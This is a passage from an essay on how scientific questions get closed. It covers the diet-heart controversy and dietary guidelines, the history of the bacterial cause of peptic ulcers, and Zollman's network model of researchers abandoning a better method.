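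Many readers did not separate the finding about cholesterol from the advice about food. Leng writes that the conference was widely regarded as ending the controversies over both, at least for a time. Levy had described a divided field in 1977. In 1985, according to *Lipid-Lowering Therapy*, he published an editorial subtitled "No Longer Whether, But Rather When, in Whom, and How?" Ahrens responded to the panel that year with a *Lancet* article asking whether anyone had really settled the diet-heart question. The panel had ended its statement with a list of research to pursue.

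### The trial nobody ran

A large trial of diet alone might have settled the matter. In the 1960s the heart institute paid for a pilot study, which showed that researchers could supply volunteers with ordinary-looking foods containing different fats. But in 1971 an expert task force advised against a full trial, largely because it might have cost as much as a billion dollars.

Diet trials are expensive because they need many participants. They need so many because heart attacks are uncommon in any one year and people gradually return to their old diets. If 5 per cent of middle-aged men had a heart attack within five years and a diet reduced this to 4 per cent, a trial would need about 13,500 men for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If poor adherence halved the benefit, it would need about 57,000.

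The government's advice in *Dietary Goals* cannot have been the reason for the task force's recommendation, which came six years earlier. The institute instead paid for the cholestyramine trial and for a trial in which 12,866 men at high risk received either their usual care or help with diet, smoking and blood pressure. The second trial ended in 1982 without a clear difference in heart deaths between the two groups. Even a clear difference would not have isolated the effect of diet, because the trial changed three things at once.

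One large trial of diet alone, the Minnesota Coronary Experiment, had already finished. It ran from 1968 to 1973 and enrolled 9,423 residents of mental hospitals and a nursing home. Its leaders were Ivan Frantz and Ancel Keys, the physiologist who had done most to promote the diet-heart hypothesis. Half the residents ate the usual hospital food, with 18.5 per cent of calories from saturated fat. For the others, kitchens halved the saturated fat by substituting corn oil and corn-oil margarine. Neither the residents nor the staff treating them knew who was on which diet.

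Cholesterol fell as planned in the corn-oil group, by 13.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in the control group, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Replacing saturated fat with veggie oil might not offer life-saving impact* (2016). But the new diet did not prevent heart attacks. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines*, an article critical of the official advice, gives the rates of heart attack and sudden death as 27.2 per 1,000 person-years on corn oil and 25.7 on the usual food. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

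Frantz did not publish these figures until 1989, sixteen years after the trial ended. He later told the science journalist Gary Taubes that the team had been disappointed with the result. Christopher Ramsden of the National Institutes of Health then recovered the original data, and in 2016 he and his colleagues published a full analysis, which found that residents whose cholesterol fell most were more likely to die.

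This does not show that lowering cholesterol killed them. *Report of the Conference on Low Blood Cholesterol* notes that serious illness can lower cholesterol, so some residents' cholesterol may have fallen because they were already dying. Only about a quarter of the residents stayed on the diets for a year or more, which is a short time for a disease that develops over decades. The margarine may also have contained trans fats.

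A study in Sydney produced a similar result, with a similar delay. Between 1966 and 1973, researchers followed 458 men who had recently had heart trouble, and told about half of them to replace saturated fat with safflower oil and margarine. They reported overall deaths in 1978, but deaths from heart disease were unpublished until Ramsden's team reported them in 2013. *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health* gives the death rate from heart disease as 16.3 per cent in the safflower group and 10.1 per cent in the control group, and notes that the study had many weaknesses.

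The missing results made the evidence for the diet look better than it was. Daisy Zamora, who worked with Ramsden on the Minnesota data, said in UNC Alumni's *Did butter get a bad rap* that incomplete publication had led people to overestimate the benefits of vegetable oil and underestimate its possible risks. The 1984 panel had no published account of the Minnesota trial, although the trial was more than eight times as large as the four trials of diet in heart patients combined. Official advice cannot explain why Frantz at first held back the results, because the trial ended four years before *Dietary Goals*. His explanation suggests that researchers can withhold evidence because of their own expectations, without official encouragement.

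### Were the critics shut out?

Two popular histories, Taubes's *Good Calories, Bad Calories* (2007) and Nina Teicholz's *The Big Fat Surprise* (2014), describe a scientific establishment that silenced its critics. Their best-known example is John Yudkin, a London nutritionist who blamed heart disease on sugar. Keys ridiculed Yudkin's theory in print, and colleagues increasingly treated him as a crank.

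But the attacks on Yudkin came before the American government had given any advice about fat, and his evidence was weak. He had reported that heart patients ate unusually large amounts of sugar, and a British Medical Research Council study failed to confirm this in 1970. Policymakers did not ignore him either. McGovern's committee invited him to testify in 1973, and four years later *Dietary Goals* advised Americans to eat about 40 per cent less sugar.

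*Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) described documents that seemed to strengthen the case for suppression. In the 1960s a sugar trade group had paid Harvard nutritionists, including Hegsted, to write a review of the evidence, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1967. The review played down the evidence against sugar, blamed fat and cholesterol, and did not disclose the payment.

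*Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (Johns and Oppenheimer, 2018) replied that nutritionists at the time routinely accepted industry money, that journals did not require them to disclose it, and that the Harvard group already considered fat the main culprit. The documents show that an industry paid for a review that suited it, but not that the money changed the reviewers' minds. Hegsted's support in 1977 for cutting sugar is some evidence that the money did not buy his loyalty.

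Daniel Steinberg, a cholesterol researcher, defended the mainstream view in *The Cholesterol Wars* (2007). He wrote that sceptics had no trouble being heard, and that their objections delayed treatment that could have saved lives. He also argued that the case against cholesterol never depended on one diet trial, because genetics, animal experiments, population studies and drug trials all supported it. Steinberg had chaired the 1984 panel, so he was defending his own conclusion, but his claim that sceptics could get published is easy to check.

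The most systematic evidence comes from Leng, who examined 62 reviews, published between 1969 and 1984, that discussed the four trials of diet in heart patients. Only one trial, in Oslo, had favoured the diet. Of the 28 reviews that supported the diet, 23 cited the Oslo trial and none of the others. Critics were more thorough, but 8 of their 17 reviews also cited trials on one side only.

| Reviews of the diet trials | First seven years | Next eight years |
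|---|---|---|
| Supported the diet | 12 | 16 |
| Reached no clear conclusion | 12 | 5 |
| Opposed the diet | 4 | 13 |

Opposition grew in the years when the government issued its first advice. Other scientists also read the critics, whose 17 opposing reviews had received 1,017 citations by 2017, compared with 651 for the 28 supporting reviews. The selective citation is a fault, but it began before the government took a position, and it involved omitting trials with inconvenient results, not keeping critics out of journals.

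Leng's counts stop at the conference, so they don't measure its effect on later publication. But the dispute continued. In 1989 the American Heart Association and the heart institute issued an 18-page rebuttal of recent arguments against the link between cholesterol and heart disease, according to Pink Sheet's *Cholesterol Relationship to Heart Disease Has Been Confirmed*. The following year the institute held a conference on the finding that people with very low cholesterol had higher death rates from some other causes.

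Access to research funding is harder to judge than access to journals. George Mann, a Vanderbilt University physician, told the Senate committee that no diet had proved effective against heart disease. He later said he had lost a federal grant because he opposed Keys. Teicholz repeats the story, which may be true but rests on Mann's own recollection.

### Total fat and saturated fat

The largest test of the advice began after the government had issued it. In 1993 the Women's Health Initiative, a federally funded research programme, began recruiting 48,835 women aged 50 to 79 for a diet trial. Researchers assigned 40 per cent of them to group sessions that taught them to reduce fat to 20 per cent of calories and eat more fruit, vegetables and grains. The other women continued to eat as they chose. The trial mainly tested whether the diet prevented breast and bowel cancer, but the researchers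 also counted heart attacks.

*Low-fat dietary pattern and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Howard, Van Horn and colleagues, 2006) reported the results after an average follow-up of about eight years. The women in the sessions had cut their fat intake by about 8 percentage points more than the others, which was short of the target. Their rate of heart disease was 3 per cent lower, which was well within the range of chance. The government had paid to test the advice even though it was already official.

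The trial was a poor test of the diet-heart hypothesis, since the women reduced fats of every kind and their blood cholesterol barely changed. But it was strong evidence that a low-fat diet as such doesn't give much protection. In the *Dietary Guidelines* for 2015 to 2020, the government dropped its upper limit on total fat and its 300-milligram limit on dietary cholesterol. Canada had reached a similar view about dietary cholesterol 38 years earlier.

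Meanwhile, the evidence that blood cholesterol causes heart disease grew stronger, particularly for the cholesterol carried by low-density lipoprotein (LDL). In 1994 Scandinavian researchers reported a trial of simvastatin, a statin drug, in 4,444 heart patients. The drug lowered LDL by about 35 per cent, and 8 per cent of the patients taking it died within about five years, compared with 12 per cent of those on a placebo.

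Genetic studies ruled out the possibility that statins prevented heart attacks only through some effect other than lowering LDL. Some people inherit variants of the PCSK9 gene that keep their LDL low for life. Parents pass on such variants more or less at random, so carriers should not differ systematically from other people in diet, income or smoking. In 2006 Cohen and colleagues reported that Black Americans with these variants had 28 per cent less LDL and 88 per cent less coronary heart disease than those without them. Only a few carriers fell ill, so the 88 per cent figure is imprecise, but later studies of other genes also linked lower LDL to less heart disease.

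These findings indirectly support limiting saturated fat. Feeding experiments show that saturated fat raises LDL, and the drug and genetic studies show that LDL causes heart disease. Eating less saturated fat should therefore lower the risk of heart disease, unless the replacement food is itself harmful. Direct evidence from diet trials is weaker, and their overall result depends on which old trials a reviewer includes. In a 2015 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, Hooper and colleagues found that reducing saturated fat cut heart attacks, strokes and related events by 17 per cent, with no clear effect on deaths.

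The result depends on which trials are included. In *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, published in January 2026, the US health and agriculture departments (HHS and USDA) excluded the Oslo trial. Its control group got about a quarter of their calories from hydrogenated fats, while the treated men received sardines in cod liver oil, so the vegetable oil may not explain why the treated men did better. Without the Oslo trial and others with similar problems, the departments found no benefit from replacing saturated fat with oils rich in linoleic acid, the main polyunsaturated fat in corn and soya oil.

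### The 2025–2030 Guidelines

Alongside that review, HHS and USDA published the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*. They recommend full-fat dairy products and list butter and beef tallow as options for cooking, but keep the limit of 10 per cent of calories from saturated fat. Immediately after the limit, they write that "more high-quality research is needed" on which fats are best for long-term health. Percy, Schweiker and Zorinsky had asked for a warning of this kind beside the goals in 1977.

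In the supporting review, HHS and USDA complain that earlier advice was "often presented as settled science" despite weak or contradictory evidence. That criticism is fair of the public statements of the 1980s, but less fair of the Senate report and the first *Guidelines*, which acknowledged the controversy. The departments promise that their list of unanswered questions will shape federal research, including new randomised trials. They also reject the old argument that such trials cost too much.

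Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was less careful when he introduced the *Guidelines*. "We are ending the war on saturated fats," he said, as quoted in Food Tank's *New Dietary Guidelines Focus on Reducing Processed Foods and Promoting Whole Foods* (2026). That statement did not mention that the limit was unchanged or that his own department considered the question open. The MAHA Report, a newsletter of Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement, goes further, calling the Minnesota and Sydney trials "the gold standard" and claiming that they were left to gather dust, although the main Minnesota result was published in 1989.

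Much of the criticism concerned how the departments chose their evidence. The departments set aside the official advisory committee's report, accusing it of viewing science through a "health equity lens", and rejected 30 of its 56 recommendations outright. One of the rejected recommendations was to replace butter with vegetable oil. Ramsden compiled the new review, and Zamora was one of its nine outside authors. Four of the nine disclosed recent money from beef, pork or dairy organisations. The American Society for Nutrition warned in *ASN seeks transparency on the scientific process behind the new Dietary Guidelines* that abandoning the established review process would undermine confidence in the advice.

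According to Close Concerns' *The US Department of Agriculture publishes a new dietary guideline for 2025-2030*, medical organisations including the American Medical Association welcomed the stronger warnings about processed food and sugary drinks. The American Heart Association, however, feared that the advice on red meat would lead people to eat too much saturated fat. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030*, nutritionists pointed to a contradiction between the foods that the *Guidelines* promote and the limit on saturated fat that they retain. On a 2,000-calorie diet, the limit is about 22 grams a day. Three cups of whole milk, which provide the recommended three servings of dairy, and one tablespoon of butter contain about 21 grams.

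## Peptic ulcer: a hypothesis dropped without an official ruling

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Most result from infection with a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and antibiotics can cure them. Several researchers proposed a bacterial cause early in the twentieth century, but by the 1940s hardly anyone writing in English was pursuing the idea, and it remained neglected until the 1980s. No government or expert panel had ruled it out, which makes the case a useful comparison for leaded petrol and dietary fat.

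### The familiar story

In most accounts, a single study delayed the discovery that a bacterium can cause ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported in a three-page paper, *Investigation of the Gastric Mucosa Spirochetes of the Human*, that he had found no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy. The field supposedly concluded that nothing could live in stomach acid, and for thirty years doctors blamed ulcers on acid and stress. Then two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the trainee physician Barry Marshall, discovered the bacterium, and the profession resisted them until the 1990s.

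*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) traces this story mainly to Warren and Marshall themselves. A history that Marshall co-wrote in 2002 claims that Palmer's words left the subject "closed to the world as if frozen in ice". Marshall had first-hand knowledge of the opposition he met in the 1980s, but not of why others had lost interest before he was born.

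### Why Palmer found no bacteria

Thin slices of stomach tissue are almost colourless, so pathologists dye them to see them under a microscope. Palmer used the routine dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, which show the stomach's own cells well but leave these bacteria very faint. A silver stain coats the bacteria with metal, so they show up black. Laboratories already used silver to find the spirochete, a corkscrew-shaped bacterium, that causes syphilis.

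Palmer even cited a paper that contained a warning about the dyes. Freedberg and Barron (1940), *The Presence of Spirochetes In Human Gastric Mucosa*, examined tissue surgically removed from 35 patients with ulcers or stomach cancer and found spiral bacteria in 13 of them. In the discussion printed after the paper, Barron disputed that routine dyes made the bacteria easy to detect and said that his team had needed a silver stain. Palmer did not use one, and reported "no structure which could reasonably be considered to be of a spirochaetal nature". Marshall quoted this sentence when he and his colleague announced their discovery in a pair of letters, Warren and Marshall (1983), *Unidentified Curved Bacilli on Gastric Epithelium in Active Chronic Gastritis*.

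The dyes may not fully explain why Palmer found none of the bacteria. If 40 per cent of his subjects carried the bacterium and his method detected it in only one carrier in 100, he would still have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding none. Rollason, Stone and Rhodes reported in 1984 that 42.6 per cent of their 310 specimens contained spiral bacteria, which were faintly visible with the routine dyes, haematoxylin and eosin.

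Palmer may therefore have seen the bacteria without recognising them. He was looking for spirochetes like those in animals' stomachs. Those usually have several twists, whereas *H. pylori* has only one or two. He may also have sampled the wrong part of the stomach, since the bacteria are most common in the antrum, the lower part. Palmer collected tissue with a suction device. Warren and Marshall credited a later instrument, the flexible endoscope (a viewing tube passed down the throat), with giving access to the antrum.

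Palmer's study included plenty of people, unlike the 1926 investigation of leaded petrol, but its method could hardly detect what he was looking for, so a larger study would have repeated all these mistakes. Pathologists can still miss the organism with the same dyes. In *Utility of ancillary stains for Helicobacter pylori*, Schuetz, Jenkins and colleagues studied 56 patients whose samples had looked free of the organism, although a chemical test had indicated infection.

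### What ulcer researchers were studying before 1954

Palmer's paper could have ended work on the bacterial hypothesis only if there was such work at the time. To check, Radomski and colleagues searched PubMed, the main database of medical papers, for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 indexed under the causes of peptic ulcer. They found 184 papers, obtained 163, and discarded one that was mislabelled in the database. They converted the remaining 162 into searchable text, looked for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch", and read each passage where one appeared.

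Only four of the 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers. Three of these only listed bacteria among possible causes or described someone else's theory. In the fourth, from 1946, Barber and Franklin looked for bacteria in the stomach and duodenum during operations. None of the papers contained "spiroch", while 145 contained "acid", which appeared on average about 15 times per paper.

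The word counts exaggerate the difference, because a paper can discuss stomach acid without claiming that acid causes ulcers. Still, four papers in eleven years is very few. A second search covered PubMed's records of all English-language papers on peptic ulcer and continued past the date of Palmer's study to 1964.

| Papers on peptic ulcer whose records mention | 1943–1953 | 1954–1964 |
|---|---|---|
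| Words beginning "bacter" | 10 | 13 |
| Words beginning "acid" | 71 | 136 |
| "Vagotomy", an operation to reduce acid | 234 | 205 |
| All papers on peptic ulcer | 2,579 | 3,251 |

Bacteria appeared in about 0.4 per cent of the records in both periods, so there is no sign of a fall after 1954. This share overstates the interest in a bacterial cause, because most of the ten early papers were about other matters, such as infections that followed a perforated ulcer.

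Radomski and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They searched only English-language papers in one database. Software had indexed 80 of the 186 original search results without human checking, so the search may have missed some papers on bacteria. Citation records from the 1950s and 1960s are too sparse to show how many scientists relied on Palmer. The team also did not examine grant applications, which might show whether anyone sought funding to study bacteria and did not get it. Because the search begins in 1943, it cannot show whether the hypothesis had faded gradually, collapsed suddenly or never been popular.

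Within those limits, the evidence suggests that researchers had gradually abandoned the question, without a ruling, well before Palmer gave them a reason to consider it closed. Kevin Zollman assumed that Palmer's paper caused the original loss of interest when he used the case to illustrate a model of how scientists share results. It probably did not, though it may have discouraged a revival.

### Why researchers had lost interest

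Early supporters of the bacterial hypothesis had blamed the wrong bacteria. In 1907 and 1908 Fenton Turck reported a link between ulcers and *Bacillus coli*, a common gut bacterium, but others could not reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then argued that streptococci spread through the blood from infected teeth, tonsils or sinuses and caused ulcers, and he recommended removing the source of infection by surgery. Later researchers could not reproduce his experiments either, and doctors saw that many people with such infections had no other illness. By 1940 his theory had lost credibility. These failures made the general idea look like one scientists had already tried, although they had no bearing on whether a different organism living in the stomach itself could cause ulcers.

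The remaining evidence was weak too. Freedberg and Barron found spiral bacteria mostly near cancers and open stomach ulcers, and rarely in tissue from patients with duodenal ulcers. They saw no evidence that the bacteria caused disease. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the bacteria settled in tissue that was already damaged.

Meanwhile, reducing acid seemed to work. "No acid, no ulcer" had been a popular rule since 1910. In 1943 Lester Dragstedt and Frederick Owens introduced vagotomy, in which a surgeon cuts the vagus nerve so that the stomach produces less acid. According to Radomski and colleagues, vagotomy remained the most effective and reliable treatment until the late 1970s. It gave researchers less reason to look for a new theory, though it came too late to explain why they had lost interest in Rosenow's.

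Stress was another proposed explanation. In 1934 the psychoanalyst Franz Alexander proposed that ulcers came from suppressed wishes, such as a wish to be fed. Other doctors described an "ulcer type" of person. During the Second World War ulcers became so common among soldiers that British doctors spoke of a "war ulcer", and many researchers began studying the effects of army life. By 1950 some researchers were combining personality, emotional strain, heredity and acid in a single theory. They could easily have added bacteria, but did not.

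### Whether the idea still deserved a test

Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer argued in 2014 that scientists should have kept studying the bacterial hypothesis in the 1950s, though not that they should have believed it. An idea can deserve investigation even when it is probably false, if it has researchable open questions and answers to the main objections.

They argue, in Radomski and colleagues' summary, that critics had three main objections and that each could already be answered. The first was Palmer's negative result, which a supporter could counter with the 1940 warning about stains. The second was that bacteria could not survive in acid, but researchers had known since the 1920s that some species tolerate acid better than others. The third was that treatments aimed at acid worked. But a treatment can relieve a disease without removing its cause, and vagotomy, one such treatment,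 had complications and sometimes killed patients.

Researchers also had leads to follow. In the discussion of the 1940 paper, Frank Gorham of St Louis said that for about ten years he had been treating stubborn ulcers with injections of bismuth, a metal used against syphilis. He called the results encouraging and wanted a further search for an organism that thrived in acid. In the late 1950s Charles Lieber and André Lefèvre found that an antibiotic stopped the stomach from turning urea into ammonia, which strongly suggested that bacteria were responsible.

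This is a good argument for a few modest studies, but they might not have succeeded. Flexible endoscopes came into clinical use only in the 1960s, and microbiologists did not develop the methods that eventually grew *H. pylori* until the 1970s. The bacterium is also hard to kill. Beratan and Hamilton (1993), in *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease*, a bibliography for the US National Library of Medicine, noted that several trials of one or even two antibiotics had failed to eradicate it. If an antibiotic trial had failed in 1955, researchers would probably have taken the result as more evidence against a bacterial cause.

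### John Lykoudis

John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in Greece, decided in 1958 that ulcers were infectious and devised a pill to treat them, containing three antibacterial drugs and vitamin A. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. Kimball Atwood tells this story on Science-Based Medicine, a website that criticises unproven treatments, and draws on a biographical chapter by Basil Rigas and Efstathios Papavassiliou.

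The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected Lykoudis's paper in 1966, and the Greek authorities repeatedly refused to approve his pill. In 1967 he proposed that professors at a state hospital treat 50 patients with it and 50 with conventional drugs. He wrote that he understood why officials would not approve the pill, but not why they would not test it. They refused again. In 1968 the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas. He also faced criminal charges, but Atwood could not find out how the case ended. Lykoudis died in 1980.

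Lykoudis was right about the general cause, but that does not prove his pill worked. His notes cover thousands of patients but do not record each patient's outcome, and the evidence of cures comes mainly from grateful patients. He never identified a bacterium. Atwood thinks Lykoudis was treated unfairly but warns that the biographers sympathised with him and that fraudulent healers tell similar stories.

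Lykoudis's fine is weak evidence that he was punished for his theory. The stated charges were distributing an unapproved medicine and publicising it to attract patients, and a doctor with orthodox views could have broken the same rules. It is more troubling that regulators refused a trial of the medicine. They put the burden of proof on him, which is normal for a new drug, but then denied him the means of meeting it. They could do this without any official statement about the cause of ulcers.

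### How long the resistance lasted after 1983

Warren first noticed the bacteria in 1979. He recalls in *Reminiscences on Helicobacter pylori* that doctors then considered it a "known fact" that the stomach could not support bacteria. His colleagues challenged him to find more cases, and he did. In 1982 he and Marshall studied 100 endoscopy patients. They repeatedly failed to grow the bacteria from the patients' samples until that April, when the laboratory left a culture in the incubator over the long Easter weekend. Staff had been throwing the dishes away after two days, but the bacteria needed longer to grow.

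The first reactions were dismissive, as in the familiar story. In 1983 the Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's report for its annual meeting, although it accepted 59 of 67 submissions. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) quotes the infectious disease specialist Martin Blaser, who heard Marshall speak that year and thought, "This guy is a madman."

But the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published the two letters in 1983 and the full study in June 1984. The study found the bacteria in 58 of the 100 patients, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers. Warren and Marshall concluded only that the bacteria "may be an important factor" in ulcers. This caution was appropriate because the study could not show whether the bacteria caused the disease or arrived afterwards, a question Marshall had raised in his 1983 letter.

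In 1984 Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. He recovered without getting an ulcer, so the experiment did not show whether the bacteria cause ulcers. To find out, researchers had to remove the bacteria from people with ulcers and see whether the ulcers came back.

Marshall and his colleagues began such a trial in April 1985. They randomly assigned 100 patients with infected duodenal ulcers to take either an acid-reducing drug or bismuth, together with either an antibiotic or a placebo. The team kept the laboratory findings from the patients and doctors (Thagard, 1997, *Ulcers and Bacteria II*). The results appeared in 1988. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92 per cent of patients without detectable bacteria and in 61 per cent of those still infected. Within a year, ulcers came back in 21 per cent of the patients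 who had lost the infection and 84 per cent of those who had not.

Critics could still reasonably object that bismuth might protect the stomach lining directly, and that patients could guess which treatment they were getting because bismuth turns stools black. In 1993 an Austrian team answered these objections by using two antibiotics without bismuth. Ulcers returned in 2 per cent of the patients given the antibiotics with an acid-reducing drug, compared with 85 per cent of those given the acid-reducing drug alone.

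An official American panel endorsed antibiotics in February 1994, almost eleven years after the first letters but only six after the Perth trial and about one after the Austrian trial. Many researchers were already studying the bacterium by then. Beratan and Hamilton listed 1,191 publications on it and related diseases from January 1988 to November 1993, or about 200 a year. Some early opponents had joined the research. Blaser became a leading researcher on *H. pylori*, and the epidemiologist David Forman, who had called Marshall's claims "totally crazy", tried to disprove them but found evidence for them.

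The change in ordinary medical practice is harder to date. Tanenbaum (2005) writes in *Delayed Gratification* that decades passed before most doctors prescribed antibiotics for ulcers. Yet *An etiologic approach to management*, an article for family doctors published in January 1994, described a dramatic change in the understanding of ulcers. After a Canadian conference in April 1997, Hunt and Thomson (1998) reported "a profound change in ulcer management" in *Canadian Helicobacter pylori Consensus Conference*. Specialists can agree on a treatment long before most doctors use it, so only prescription counts could show how long the delay was. The delay was partly practical, because as late as 1993, according to Beratan and Hamilton, there was no generally accepted, safe and effective treatment for the infection.

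### The 1994 consensus statement

The American endorsement came from an NIH consensus conference, the same procedure that produced the 1984 statement on cholesterol. Marshall helped plan the conference and spoke at it, but did not sit on the 14-member panel. Doubters also spoke, and one gave a talk called "Limitations of the *Helicobacter pylori* Hypothesis".

NIH's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994) recommended antimicrobial drugs for every ulcer patient with the infection, whether the ulcer was new or had returned. This was a closure statement of the "remedy is known" kind. Doctors no longer needed to ask whether such patients should receive antibiotics, and the recommendation overturned the practice of treating them with acid-reducing drugs alone. It was also correct. The finding was already spreading among specialists, and the panel made it a simple instruction backed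 by NIH's authority.

The panel was more cautious about the cause. It accepted that the bacterium causes gastritis but called a causal link with ulcers "more difficult to establish", because most infected people never get an ulcer and nobody had reproduced the disease in an animal. It wrote that the strongest evidence for a causal link was that ulcers seldom returned once the infection had gone. It advised against routine treatment for infected people without ulcers and described the link with stomach cancer as a subject for further research.

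The ulcer panel's conclusions stayed much closer to the patients researchers had studied than the 1984 cholesterol panel's did. The ulcer panel also listed unanswered questions, including how the bacterium spreads, how it causes disease, whether treatment prevents cancer and which drugs work best.

Even so, John Graham objected to the statement in 1995, arguing that medical bodies should not issue such documents until someone had satisfied Koch's postulates, the traditional test for proving that a microbe causes a disease. Researchers must find the microbe in diseased tissue, grow it in isolation and then produce the disease with it. Nobody had yet done the last step for ulcers. Thagard replied that doctors accept bacterial causes for leprosy and typhoid fever even though not every postulate has been met, and that curing a disease by removing a microbe is also experimental evidence. Under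 Graham's rule, patients would have gone without an effective treatment while researchers looked for an animal in which to produce ulcers. Researchers continued that search after the NIH statement, and by 2001 they had satisfied the postulates for ulcers in Mongolian gerbils.

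## A model of how researchers stop testing a possibility

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model in which honest researchers who reason correctly can permanently abandon the better of two methods. After a run of bad luck with the better method, they all switch to the other one, and nobody then produces the results that would reveal the mistake. Zollman used the model to explain why medicine neglected the bacterial theory of ulcers, but the revised history of that case has undermined his explanation. The same mechanism could still operate elsewhere, and it would explain how a mistaken closure statement could keep a question closed without anyone suppressing evidence.

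### How the model works

The model is a version of the "bandit problem", named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Playing the machine that looks better usually earns more in the short term, but the gambler learns about the other only by playing it. In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal extended the problem to groups of people who see some of one another's results. Zollman treated the players as researchers and the machines as rival methods, such as two treatments for a disease.

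Each round has four steps:

1. Every researcher estimates how often each method succeeds and picks the one with the higher estimate.
2. The researcher uses that method a fixed number of times and counts the successes.
3. The researcher shares the count with certain colleagues, known as neighbours.
4. Everyone revises their estimates, using their own results and their neighbours'.

The model represents a researcher's belief about a method as a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), a curve showing how likely the researcher thinks each possible success rate is. The mean of the distribution, a/(a + b), is the researcher's estimate of the success rate. After s successes and f failures, the belief becomes Beta(a + s, b + f). The larger a and b are, the more new data it takes to shift the estimate.

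Researchers in the model never use a method they think is worse just to learn about it. Zollman defended this assumption by arguing that science rewards current success, and that each researcher would rather leave the exploring to somebody else. The assumption creates the trap, because once everyone prefers method A, every new trial is a trial of A and the estimate of method B stops changing. Researchers will go back to B only if A does so badly that its estimate falls below B's. If A is an old method whose success rate everybody knows, its estimate cannot fall, so they will never go back to B.

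Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), gave an example of how researchers can abandon a better treatment. Four medical researchers consider a new treatment that is better than the old one. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two try it. Each has a 40 per cent chance of a discouraging result, so there is a 16 per cent chance that both get one. If both do and all four researchers hear about it, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tries the treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

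### Adding an official report

Zollman's model contains no government or expert panel. The simplest way to add one is to treat its report as a set of trial results that everybody sees. The numbers below are illustrative. The known method succeeds half the time, and everybody knows this. The doubtful method actually succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but researchers have little experience with it and start with a Beta(3, 2) prior for its success rate.

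| Event | Belief about the doubtful method | Estimated success rate | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | Under way |
| Official report, counted as 8 successes in 20 trials | Beta(11, 14) | 0.44 | Stops |
| Years of work with the known method | Beta(11, 14) | 0.44 | None |
| A small group ignores the report and gets 30 successes in 50 trials | Beta(41, 34) | 0.55 | Resumes |

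The report could be wrong by chance alone, because a method with a 60 per cent success rate succeeds eight or fewer times in 20 trials about 6 per cent of the time. The small group keeps testing because it still holds the original belief. To lift everyone's pooled estimate above one half, it needs at least 27 successes in its 50 trials, and it has about an 84 per cent chance of getting them.

The outcome depends on how much weight researchers give the report. If they count it as 200 trials with 80 successes, their belief falls to Beta(83, 122), with a mean of 0.40. The small group would then need about 195 trials at its 60 per cent success rate to revive the method, compared with about 15 if researchers count the report as 20 trials. Researchers can easily give a report too much weight. If a panel only reviewed trials that researchers had already taken into account, treating its report as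 new evidence would count those trials twice.

### Sparse communication and stubborn researchers

Zollman wanted to know which communities avoid the trap, so he simulated groups with different patterns of communication. In a "cycle", researchers form a ring and each hears only from the two beside them. A "wheel" is a cycle with one member who exchanges results with everyone. In a "complete" network, everybody hears from everybody. The two methods' success rates differed by only a tenth of a percentage point. Each researcher made 1,000 trials a round for 10,000 rounds. Researchers began with weak beliefs, represented by beta distributions whose two parameters were each between 0 and 4.

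The cycle was the most likely to end with everyone using the better method, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six researchers and found that those with more connections were, on average, less reliable. Simulations of six researchers in the 2007 paper show why. After disappointing results with the better method, four times as many researchers changed methods in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one researcher still used the better method, that researcher was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round in the complete network. But good results also spread slowly in sparse networks, so researchers in them take much longer to agree.

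The closest equivalent to an official source in this work is Bala and Goyal's "royal family", a few people whose results everyone sees. They proved that an infinitely long line of researchers, each hearing only from their neighbors, will settle on the truth under mild assumptions. Adding a royal family removes the guarantee, because its unlucky results can mislead everyone at once. But Zollman found that the wheel, which has one such member, still did better than the complete network. The number of connections predicted failure, but how unequally they were distributed did not. An expert panel is therefore no more dangerous than any other source that everyone hears, unless people give its findings extra weight.

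Stubbornness can also keep researchers testing a method. In the worked example, a researcher who began at Beta(30, 20) would have the same initial estimate as the others, 0.60, but the report would lower it only to 0.54, the mean of Beta(38, 32), so this researcher would continue testing. Zollman simulated groups of seven with increasingly strong initial beliefs. When the two numbers in each initial Beta distribution could be as high as about 3,000, the three networks did equally well. With still stronger beliefs, the complete network did best, and the sparse networks got worse because their members heard too little evidence to agree within 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test each option properly and then ends.

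### How often the effect appears

Some philosophers took these results as a practical warning. Michael Strevens wrote in 2010 that scientists might do better to know less about their colleagues' beliefs if "a few authoritative pronouncements would stifle much-needed diversity". *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) quotes this passage and shows that sparse communication helps only under narrow conditions.

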